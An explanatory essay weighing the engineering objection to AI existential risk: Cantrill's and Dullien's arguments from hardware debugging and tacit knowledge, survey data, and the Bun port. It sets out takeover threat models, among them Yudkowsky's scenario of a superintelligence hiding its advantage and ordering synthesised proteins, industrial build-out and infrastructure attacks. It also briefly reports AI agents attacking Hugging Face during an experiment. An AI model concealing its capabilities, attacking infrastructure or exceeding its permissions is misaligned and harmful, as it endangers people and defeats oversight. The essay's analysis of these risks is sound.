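# The engineering objection to AI existential risk: does the difficulty of the physical world limit the harm AI could do?

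## What scenario does the objection reject, and what exactly does it claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's ability to shape its own future. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures, including the heads of several leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

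People who make the engineering objection argue that those who fear extinction from AI have little hands-on engineering experience, and so underestimate how slow, costly and failure-prone physical work is. They argue that however fast an AI thinks, it still has to wait for parts to arrive, cells to grow and prototypes to fail.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. Engineers made it again after chatbots made AI risk a public subject: Bryan Cantrill in *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), a talk about building server computers; the security engineer Thomas Dullien in *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024); and the hardware maker George Hotz, who writes as geohot, in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026).

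### Terms

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which applied that term to two kinds of outcome: the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth, and a permanent and drastic cut in its potential. Bostrom contrasted these with disasters he called endurable, such as a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime. Either would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. The distinction depends on whether recovery is possible, so the number of deaths matters only if it affects recovery. For example, the Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered.

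A catastrophe here means a very large loss of life or a social collapse from which humanity could still recover. The distinction matters for the engineering objection because a proof that AI will never cause extinction would not rule out an AI-assisted plague that kills hundreds of millions of people.

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the world, with or without extinction. People might go on living, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems make every important decision. If the loss is permanent, it counts as an existential risk even if nobody dies. To take control, an AI might only need to physically hold the systems that everyone depends on, whereas to kill everyone it would have to reach even people on remote islands.

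A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Fast takeoff means a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months. The term describes a change in what AI systems can do, but critics sometimes treat it as if it also described how fast the physical world changes. An AI could in principle improve from human level to far beyond it in a month by rewriting software that runs on existing chips, while the first factory it designed could take two more years to build. The physical world limits the takeoff only if further improvement needs new hardware. In that case, making a chip, which takes three months by Hotz's figure, becomes a physical bottleneck, meaning a step that more thinking cannot shorten.

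### The Bankless scenario

The story that critics usually attack comes from *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview that the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released on 20 February 2023. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for years that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though he put the danger from the ChatGPT of the time at zero. When the hosts asked what a superintelligence would be like, he described a sequence of events.

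The scenario begins in a research laboratory that has found a better algorithm or bought far more computing power. Its AI crosses a threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and the improvements compound until the AI has an immense technological advantage, which it hides. It then emails instructions to companies that make DNA and proteins to order, and pays an unsuspecting person to mix the products. The mixture produces an artificial counterpart of the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins. Natural proteins are folded chains held in shape by fairly weak forces. The artificial ribosome instead builds with diamondoid, a material whose atoms are held together by strong chemical bonds, as in diamond. It makes tiny diamondoid "bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, and a couple of days later everyone on Earth dies in the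 same second.

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI harms people without hating them, because its goal doesn't involve them and they are made of atoms it can use for something else.

The last physical steps depend on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed class of machines that would build objects atom by atom. No general version exists, and engineers dispute whether one could. The idea of ordering its ingredients by post is older than the interview. In 2008, Kelly quoted a version in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It then sends rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better devices.

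Yudkowsky presented the diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound, not a forecast. A human had managed to think of the plan, and a smarter planner could presumably improve on it. He compared such a planner to the chess program Stockfish. A human player cannot predict Stockfish's next move but can predict with confidence that Stockfish will win. By the same reasoning, refuting the diamondoid bacteria removes one example but does not change the prediction that humans would be defeated.

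Engineers find this unsatisfying, with some reason. If every specific plan is only an illustration, no fact about materials or manufacturing can count against the general prediction. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, rejects the chess comparison outright. The better player can win at chess without a supply chain. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects that writers on AI extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how the killing would happen. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof, that is, whether people who predict extinction must describe a workable plan or whether a sufficient advantage in intelligence makes the details unimportant.

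### What other people fear

Many people who worry about AI do not rely on the Bankless scenario. The May 2023 statement does not describe how extinction would happen, and its signatories did not have to agree on that. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a superintelligence kill humanity in 2030, but only after a long industrial build-out. As Kaveh recounts it, the AI wants to cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and people are in the way. To answer that story, an engineer has to show that factories and robots cannot multiply so quickly, since doubts about self-copying diamond bacteria do not apply to it.

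Others worry that AI could attack machinery that already exists. In September 2026 areoform, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, blamed fears about AI on "industrial illiteracy", concentrating on how hard it is to grow viruses and bacteria and to repeat biological results from one laboratory to the next. Another reader asked whether bioweapons were really the main worry. That reader pointed to attacks like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, on critical infrastructure, and added that destroying things is generally much easier than creating them. For such an attack the AI would not have to manufacture anything, because people have already built the pumps, the power grids and the controllers that run them.

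### Three claims inside one objection

The engineering objection contains three claims, though it is usually presented as one. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

- The claim about people: those who fear extinction from AI lack engineering experience.
- The claim about the world: physical change needs experiments, materials, time and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.
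- The conclusion: AI therefore cannot cause an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a builder tells a worried neighbour that nobody can put up a house in a week, because concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength, plaster has to dry, and windows sometimes arrive in the wrong size. All of this is true. But if the builder also assumes that she knows nothing about building, that may be wrong, since she could be a retired bricklayer. Even if she has no building experience, that alone would not make her fears mistaken.

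The builder has answered her if she fears that a house will appear next door by Friday. He hasn't if she fears that the new house will block her light by next summer, because even a slow build will be finished by then. Nor has he if she fears that her own house will burn down, which takes an evening and involves no building. In both of these cases he is right that building is slow, but she still has reason to worry.

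The example is only about logic, and it leaves open whether AI resembles the house by Friday, the house by next summer or the fire. It shows that inferring safety from physical difficulty requires another premise, that every route to an existential catastrophe includes physical steps difficult enough to stop the process or to let people stop it. This premise is most plausible in the Bankless scenario, because the AI must invent a whole new kind of manufacturing and use it within days. It needs a separate defence for attacks on existing infrastructure, and another for an industrial build-out that takes years and that people may be paying for.

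The claim about people concerns their practical experience. Cantrill traces the fascination with intelligence to people who "need to do more things with their hands", and Dullien writes that few people in the discussion seem to have worked in manufacturing, materials science or even basic woodworking. If Cantrill and Dullien are right, readers have a reason to put less trust in those people's guesses about physical difficulty, but they still don't know how difficult anything is. A theorist without practical experience can still have read the right engineers, and experience as a machinist doesn't prevent mistakes about viruses.

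The objection also differs from two other kinds of scepticism. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence and are many key innovations away from one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire for self-preservation. Engineers can accept, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could be built and would want to preserve itself, and still object. Kelly thought in 2008 that machines smarter than humans were probably possible, but that not much would happen the day after one appeared. Better AI reasoning weakens Newport's position directly, but it weakens the engineers' position only to the extent that reasoning can replace physical work, speed it up, or get someone else to do it.

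### Four strengths of the conclusion

The claim that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe can mean that such a catastrophe is impossible, or only that it would be slow, detectable or costly. Engineers often switch between these meanings within a few paragraphs, and each would be reassuring for a different reason.

If the catastrophe is impossible, monitoring, regulation and safety research are unnecessary, because no sequence of actions open to an AI leads to it. Hotz comes close to this claim when he writes that no quality of AI output can turn lead into gold, as does Dullien in pointing out that a superintelligence would still be subject to thermodynamics. Both statements are true, but they rule out only what violates physical law, which leaves many possibilities open. Physical law can exclude a particular machine, but excluding every route to catastrophe is much harder, especially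 since nuclear weapons and pandemic viruses already exist.

If an AI needs ten years where the Bankless scenario allows days, people can use those years to study the system, build defences or change course. But a delay does not prevent harm by itself, and how much it helps depends heavily on its length, since "slow" could mean six months or fifty years. Hotz, for example, denies that there will be a fast takeoff, but he writes in the same post that machines, or some hybrid, are probably humanity's successor species in the long term. His denial is about timing, and it is compatible with an outcome that many people would call existential.

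Other engineers think people might detect an AI's attack in time to stop it. Dullien argues that every useful move in a conflict carries risk, so an AI acting on uncertain information would make mistakes and give people several opportunities to respond. Kaveh likewise doubts that anyone could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack unnoticed. These arguments depend on somebody looking, recognising what they see, and being able and willing to act on it. People might do all of this for a suspicious DNA order. A chain of robot factories would be visible from the road, but that would protect nobody if its investors and the local government were pleased with it.

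High cost would keep out actors who cannot pay, such as a lone terrorist or a stray program with a stolen bank account. It would also help governments control large projects, which need money, equipment and materials from identifiable suppliers. areoform takes roughly this position, saying that the worst case can happen but would take billions of dollars of work spread over hundreds of institutions, and that no AI agent will "just" do it. But cost deters only those who have to pay it. Companies may well pay for automated laboratories and factories for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI that later gained control of these facilities would not have to pay for them.

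A slow plan gives people a better chance to respond than a fast one only if they notice it early enough to act. High cost tends to make a plan both slower and easier to detect, because big projects take time and leave records. But showing that a plan would be slow, detectable or costly does not show that it is impossible. For instance, the time it takes to haul material across the globe supports "not by 2030" much better than it supports "probably never".

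The two claims also lead to different practical advice. Two engineers who agree on every fact about chip factories can still disagree about whether governments should monitor AI developers. An engineer who thinks the catastrophe is impossible will see monitoring as a waste of money, while one who thinks it is merely detectable is relying on someone to watch for it.

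## What do engineers who make the objection say from their own work?

Bryan Cantrill has given the most detailed account. By his 2023 talk, he had spent four years at Oxide Computer, which he co-founded. Oxide had designed a server rack almost from scratch, including the computers, the network switch, the backplane that connects them without loose cables, and the software down to the lowest level.

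When people describe how AI could cause extinction, Cantrill says, the AI usually gets hold of nuclear weapons, makes a new bioweapon or develops molecular nanotechnology. He leaves nuclear weapons to the specialists who have worried about them since the start of the atomic age. In the other two cases, the AI has to engineer something that does not exist yet. Cantrill admits that he has no experience in either field, but he thinks a new computer is surely simpler than a new bioweapon or a nanomachine. He therefore argues that if intelligence alone could not have produced the computer, it will not produce the weapons.

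### Two faults in a new computer

Oxide's processor, an AMD chip called Milan, would not come out of reset, the waiting state that a chip stays in until its power supply is ready. The engineers had followed the documented power-up sequence, but the processor sat idle for 1.25 seconds and then started the sequence again. They suspected the power, but it measured well, and improving it further did not stop the resets. They then tried connecting pins that the design left unconnected, though this should have made no difference. This was slow work with tiny wires, and they still did not find the cause.

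After several weeks they traced the fault to the voltage regulator, which supplies the processor with power. The processor requests a certain voltage, and the regulator should set it and then send a confirmation. Because of a bug in its firmware (its built-in software), the regulator set the right voltage but never sent the confirmation, so the processor couldn't verify its power and didn't start. AMD's own tool for checking the power didn't test for the confirmation. Once the regulator had corrected firmware, the processor started.

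The network card, made by Chelsio, would not start at first because the design specified a 1,000-ohm resistor where the card needed a 499-ohm one. The engineers discovered this by taking a working card and trying to break it. Once the card did start, some of its data connections to the processor failed on some start-ups. The engineers decoded the processor's internal status records and could see where the start-up went wrong, but not why. Eventually they found that the card worked if they reset it twice.

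This requirement had gone unnoticed in ordinary computers because their start-up software, the BIOS, has sent a second reset for several generations. Cantrill thinks this is probably because of some device from the 1980s or 1990s. Chelsio confirmed that its cards had needed the second reset for 19 years. When Oxide replaced the BIOS with its own code, it removed that reset without knowing the card needed it.

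In both cases, someone who reasoned carefully from the documents would have concluded that the machine should work, because the documents were wrong or incomplete. A faster thinker with the same documents would only have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner. Cantrill finds this pattern across Oxide's faults, which often arose where two components met. The breakthrough was often something that "shouldn't" have worked, and in the talk he says that a hyper-intelligent being would not even have suggested it.

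He therefore credits the team's character: its resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity. In another case, files became corrupted at random while Oxide was installing software. Cantrill recalls that someone a little less expert than the others made the decisive observation, that the memory addresses involved all looked similar. He argues that computer programs have no willpower or drive, let alone the deeper qualities he credits in the team. He thinks they can be useful to engineers but cannot engineer autonomously, and he puts the extinction risk from AI at "de minimis", too small to matter.

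### Is debugging something other than intelligence?

Liron Shapira (2025) spent 65 minutes answering the talk on his podcast, Doom Debates, in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*. A tweet by Shapira had earlier prompted Cantrill and Leventhal (2023) to record a podcast rebuttal, *Okay, Doomer*. Shapira completely disagrees with what he takes to be Cantrill's claim, that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to do better than a team of human engineers.

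There is a good case for disagreeing, and much of it depends on what "intelligence" means. Cantrill uses the word for roughly what an exam measures, and he says it would be comical to hire an engineering team on test results alone. People who fear a superintelligence usually mean something broader, the ability to work out how to reach a goal in an unfamiliar situation. That would include noticing an odd number, doubting a manual and choosing the next experiment, so by this definition Oxide's engineers were using intelligence for weeks.

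A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a good reasoner could come to suggest something that "shouldn't" work. Suppose the engineers are 80% confident that weak power is stopping the processor, and give 20% to some cause that the documents don't mention. If weak power were to blame, improving it would cure the fault 19 times out of 20. They improve the power and the fault remains. The first explanation now has a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the second has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the probability of an undocumented cause has risen from 20% to about 83%. A superintelligence that could update its beliefs in this way would start trying strange things as soon as the sensible ones had failed.

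The same calculation also supports part of Cantrill's argument. The reasoner's confidence changed only because somebody improved the power and looked at the result. A reasoner can need fewer experiments by choosing better ones, but somebody still has to do them. Cantrill's daughter likes to point out that AI has no arms or legs, and he takes this seriously as a point about the means of production. This point is stronger than his argument about character because it doesn't depend on what counts as intelligence or on whether a program can be curious.

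Oxide found and fixed these faults. The processor fault took several weeks. A later fault occurred because a factory machine had loaded the wrong reel of parts. The engineers traced it in about 80 minutes and then had some 1,200 cards reworked in about 96 hours. The company had a working rack roughly four years after it started. An AI only as capable as Oxide's staff, with people to do the soldering, could presumably have done the same in a similar time. So the case histories are good evidence that building new hardware is slow and prone to failure, but they don't show that an AI could never do it or that the risk is negligible.

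Success stories like Oxide's understate how often such projects fail, which supports Cantrill's argument. Each of these faults could have left Oxide with no product, and a company that never found its missing message would probably not be giving talks about it. But his argument from computers to weapons is weaker than he suggests. The comparison with a new computer is much more convincing for nanotechnology than for biology, because the kind of nanomachine he has in mind has no working predecessor, while working pathogens already exist in nature.

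### What writing leaves out

Oxide's engineers had trouble with the documents for one machine. Thomas Dullien makes a similar complaint about human writing in general in *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (July 2024). Probability textbooks are full of biased coins. Dullien, a mathematician by training, once spent a drunken evening with another mathematician trying to make one with pliers, tape and a stack of coins. They found it very hard to get even a reliable 52:48 bias. A coin bent enough to matter no longer looked like a coin, and two glued discs of unequal weight would hardly balance on their edge.

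Even checking such a coin is slow, because the random variation in the share of heads shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. After 2,500 tosses of a fair coin, the standard error is 0.5/√2,500, or one percentage point, so a coin that lands heads 52% of the time is only two standard errors from fair. At five seconds a toss, that many tosses take about three and a half hours.

Dullien concludes that an AI that learns from human text will never understand why biased coins are hard to make. That goes too far, because he has now written the difficulty down and a language model can read his essay. His more general claim is easier to defend. People publish textbook exercises far more often than accounts of failed practical attempts, so even someone who had read everything ever written would have a distorted picture of what is easy.

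Dullien also points to apprenticeship. He says that nobody has become a good chef just by reading cookbooks, and that economies that are good at making things all have some system, formal or not, in which beginners learn beside experienced workers. His industrial example is chipmaking. He thinks it is safe to assume that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document the major chipmakers ever put on a computer. China has plenty of people to study those documents, yet it could not make cutting-edge chips. He says it lacked process knowledge, the details of how to run the manufacturing steps.

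Dullien's example supports the broader claim that information alone is not enough, but it doesn't show how much of the gap was due to missing tacit knowledge. Dullien assumes the theft happened, and export controls at the time also kept Chinese firms from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Without those machines, a chipmaker with every document and all the tacit knowledge would still be stuck.

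Few countries can reliably make cheap, high-quality tips for ballpoint pens, and Dullien recalls that China celebrated in 2017 when it finally could. China already made far more complicated things, but it had struggled to make a tiny metal ball in a socket. It did eventually succeed, as Oxide did with its rack.

### The whale and the risky move

Dullien then argues that "you can't think yourself to world domination". If scale is all that intelligence needs, he says, an orca or a sperm whale may already be a superintelligence. He asks how quickly the whale could plan and carry out the killing of all humans if it had all of humanity's written knowledge and a keyboard for emailing people. A whale lacks thumbs and fire, and Dullien believes that people owe their position to the combination of intelligence, upright bodies with opposable thumbs, and an environment where fire is possible.

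The whale thought experiment changes too much at once. A whale has no hands, but nothing suggests that it could read the library or write an email either. Its failure therefore tells us little about a system that has no body but writes fluent emails and working software. Such a system would also be writing to people who already have thumbs and fire, and the thought experiment doesn't help us judge whether they would do physical work for it.

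His stronger point is that every useful move in a conflict carries risk. He draws on wargaming, in which planners give each unit a probability of destroying its target, usually based on real data, and use random numbers to decide what happens. Failed moves are normal. He is baffled that in stories of AI takeover, the machine always has a sequence of moves with almost no risk and nobody notices anything until it is too late.

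The arithmetic of long plans supports Dullien's argument. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and any failure ruins the plan, it works only about 36% of the time. But if the AI can try each step a second time, the chance of passing a step rises to 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 20 rises to about 95%. So the argument depends on the consequences of a failed step. A botched chemical order might go unnoticed, and the AI could order again, whereas a failed attack on an army would reveal both the attacker and its intention. Dullien's argument is therefore stronger for open conflict than for preparations that look like ordinary business until late in the plan.

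### Cheap failures in software

Dullien suggests why software people in particular might miss this. He writes that generations of electrical and chip engineers have given programmers an environment in which theory is usually close to practice, so work that involves dust, sun and radiation is a sobering change.

In 2026 areoform developed the same idea in a charge of "industrial illiteracy". The charge responded to a post of 8 September by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had drawn more than 150 million views. areoform asked whether such people had ever tried to make a lightbulb. Software costs almost nothing to distribute, areoform argued, and this hides the real toll of its failures, which is spread over time, prototypes and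 users. An AI can retry a mathematical proof for hours until one attempt succeeds. Doing that with a pressure vessel is a bad idea, and areoform alluded to a vessel that now lies at the bottom of the ocean.

Biological measurements are also noisy. areoform cites a study in which 88 laboratories measured the fluorescence of the same three engineered constructs in *E. coli* bacteria. The results had a standard deviation of 1.54-fold, which the study described as remarkably precise. An AI that has to learn from measurements like these will need many repeats. That will slow it down, though noise hasn't stopped human biologists from learning. areoform also points to a laboratory trial in which AI did not significantly help novices carry out core tasks from start to finish.

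Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, made a more playful version of the case ten years earlier in a conference talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein, who was physically strong, would have had to use force and might still have struggled. Cegłowski added that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip again. He meant that much of what people call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation and its tools.

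The island is the best of these examples, and it is consistent with what both Cantrill and Dullien say. It shows that a lone mind cannot rebuild industry quickly. But an AI would start in data centres, with suppliers, customers and a payment system around it, and the example doesn't show how well an AI could use the industry that already exists.

Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was enjoyable to think about but could not be tested with the technology of 2016. Researchers still cannot test extinction by experiment, but they can now observe how AI systems behave when they have tools and goals. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an experiment on the agents' hacking ability. Newport, who is skeptical of extinction scenarios, treats the attack as evidence of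 the harm to expect, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

One of Cegłowski's jokes counts against the objection, because it makes the difficulty of engineering a reason to worry about AI. "We can't build anything right", he told the audience, not even a secure webcam, so nobody should expect to program reliable ethics into a self-improving machine. If complex systems usually fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, that applies to the safeguards around an AI as well as to the AI's plans.

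By September 2026 Cantrill sounded more modest. In a reply to Coxon, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), he wrote that Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining either, and was not an expert on them. Cantrill argued that the people who make such claims should have to explain them. On a podcast that summer, he had asked for a biologist, or someone with experience of bioweapons, to weigh in. That request is fair. It leaves the question to people who know the subject, and it is easier to defend than his 2023 argument, which drew conclusions about biology from his experience of building a computer.

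### Predictions about AI engineers

Some of these writers described what AI could not do when they wrote. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, published in autumn 2025, Newport wrote that people with engineering experience can study new technology and make reasonable predictions about it. He compared the debate about superintelligence to a bioethics conference on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs when nobody knows how to clone one. His evidence was that the best coding models seemed to struggle to consistently produce anything more advanced than "basic vibe coding demos", small programs that a user gets by describing them to an AI in ordinary language.

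Within a year, the example of Bun had made that description out of date. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Anthropic's model Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he had access to a model that had not yet been released to the public.

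He ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. They rewrote 535,496 lines of code in about two days, and each change had to pass two adversarial reviews. The new code did not yet compile, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program, so Claude spent roughly another 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors. The new version has been running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, since 17 June 2026. Willison reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

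A successful rewrite doesn't refute Newport's prediction that superintelligence is not close, but it does remove the evidence he gave for it. It also weakens his claim that engineering experience makes for reliable forecasts in this field, since his description of the present stayed accurate for only months. In September 2026 Newport argued instead that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. A superintelligence safety researcher had already answered the tyrannosaur comparison in the comments under Newport's 2025 essay. The researcher agreed that language models are not the path to superintelligence, but argued that a talk about fences would be quite sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a tyrannosaur and disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen.

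Cantrill's statement that AI cannot engineer autonomously is harder to judge. AI did a very large piece of engineering in the port, but Sumner chose the goal and organised the work. The port was also easier than designing something new, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, whereas Oxide's engineers had no finished rack to copy. Still, it bears directly on the qualities that Cantrill thought programs lacked. In 2023 he told his audience that he didn't see AI having teamwork. Three years later, dozens of copies of one model divided up the port, criticised each other's work and kept going through 1,600 errors. Whether or not this counts as teamwork or resilience, it served the same purpose, which matters more for judging what AI can build.

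His complaints about AI have changed too. In April 2026, in a passage that Willison quotes, Cantrill wrote that language models lack the virtue of laziness. Work takes them no effort, so they pile up code where a person with limited time would look for something simpler. This is a serious criticism of the designs they produce, but it is nearly the opposite of saying that they lack the drive to persist. A team facing weeks of blind experiments on a silent processor might want a worker that doesn't tire. Cantrill still regards AI as a tool, and a useful one. In a January 2026 podcast episode, he, Leventhal and two guests discussed how rigorous use of language models can make systems much more robust.

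There is much less public evidence about hardware. In no well-known project comparable to the Bun port has an AI taken a new circuit board from first power-on to a working product, so Cantrill's claim remains largely untested in the field he was talking about. *A World Model for Operations* (Beckett, 2026) gives a reason to expect slower progress there. Dave Beckett is a production engineer at the data-centre company Crusoe, which means he keeps large computer systems running. He argues that AI became good at coding because code is easy to check. A machine can compile a program, run the tests and get a pass or a fail, and it can do this a million times while a model learns. In production engineering, correctness has many dimensions and changes over time, and engineers often discover a mistake only when the system breaks.

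Oxide's faults fall on both sides of this line. The corrupted files were a software problem, which the engineers exposed by adding checksums, short codes that reveal whether data has changed. Present AI systems are well suited to that sort of search. The second reset was already in old BIOS code, and an AI that compared the two start-up procedures might have found it quickly. The silent regulator is a mixed case. The test had a clear result, since the processor either started or didn't, and an AI with a recording of the signals might have noticed that a message was missing. But somebody had to attach the probe. An AI could have listed a hundred experiments on the unconnected pins in a minute, but each would still have needed a person to do delicate work by hand with a tiny wire.

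## Do people who warn of AI extinction lack engineering experience, and would it matter?

Many of the best-known people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have never worked in manufacturing, so the claim that they lack engineering experience is partly right. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher and writer, and Bostrom is a philosopher. But "engineering experience" can mean building AI systems, writing other software, making hardware or handling materials in a laboratory, and someone can have years of one and none of the others. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the risk of extinction seriously, did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI. They know a great deal about how AI systems learn, but that knowledge is little help in estimating how long it takes to get a chemical plant running.

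### Who signed the warnings

Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence warning of May 2023. Most of the signatories near the top are AI researchers and company executives, but Martin Hellman is an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, and Jaime Fernández Fisac teaches electrical and computer engineering at Princeton. Others know about catastrophes from other causes, such as Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons, and Angela Kane, who was the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Job titles are only a rough guide to experience, though, since Hellman is famous for cryptography, which is closer to mathematics than to manufacturing.

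*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster, including two from people with clear experience of working with the physical world. Elon Musk, who has run a rocket company since 2002, puts the chance at 10–30%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who took a doctorate in biophysics before moving into AI, puts it at 10–25%. So some people who fear AI have built machines or worked in laboratory science, though most may not have.

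The same list shows that experience of building AI does little to settle how likely "doom" is. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton puts the probability at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%, while LeCun puts it below 0.01%. LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than the other two, despite their very similar careers. Some of the gap may arise because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader, but differing definitions are unlikely to explain all of it.

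In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A copy of the list made on 28 July by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Most of the job titles are in software or AI research. A few signatories work on robotics or hardware, and others include a recruiter, a labour economist and some salespeople. Many give no title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", so the list doesn't show what they did earlier in their careers.

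The signatories were a small minority of the companies' employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or worried about their jobs.

The signatories warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they did not mention extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters left it out deliberately so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI expect fast progress and worry about keeping control, but not that they have thought about factories or pathogens.

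Some of them went further that September, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and wrote the post that areoform was answering. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Both men have first-hand knowledge of how AI systems are changing. Christiano, though, was warning about disempowerment, not specifically extinction.

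### What AI researchers say when asked

Open letters attract people who already agree with them, so surveys are a better guide to what a whole profession thinks. The best-known are by AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted.

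One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

With such a low response rate, worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. If researchers that worried were twice as likely to reply as the others, correcting for this would leave 25 worried researchers for every 50 unworried ones. That is a third of the profession, which is still far more than a fringe.

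The wording of the survey question is a bigger problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey for framing its question around extinction. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who thinks AI could never reach the last people on remote islands could still answer 5%. Some respondents may have used 5% to mean "I can't rule it out", because people rarely give a number as low as 0.1%.

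Grace and colleagues found that small changes of wording could have large effects on forecasts. The AI researchers they surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. This suggests that AI researchers don't have settled views about how quickly AI will change work in the real world, which is the kind of judgement that engineers distrust.

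AI researchers may also know little about the arguments for the risk they are estimating. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry read about them.

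A larger survey found less alarm among AI researchers. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London questioned 4,260 of them, 71% of whom had doctorates. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and read and sorted the answers by hand. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate represented researchers' views. The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they did not, because researchers mostly worried about other things.

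These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5%, think the benefits are greater, and still name disinformation when asked for their main worry, because an open question measures what comes to mind first. The UCL answers are also more than two years old. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Support for a policy can't be compared directly with a probability of extinction, but this result suggests that unease is now common in the profession.

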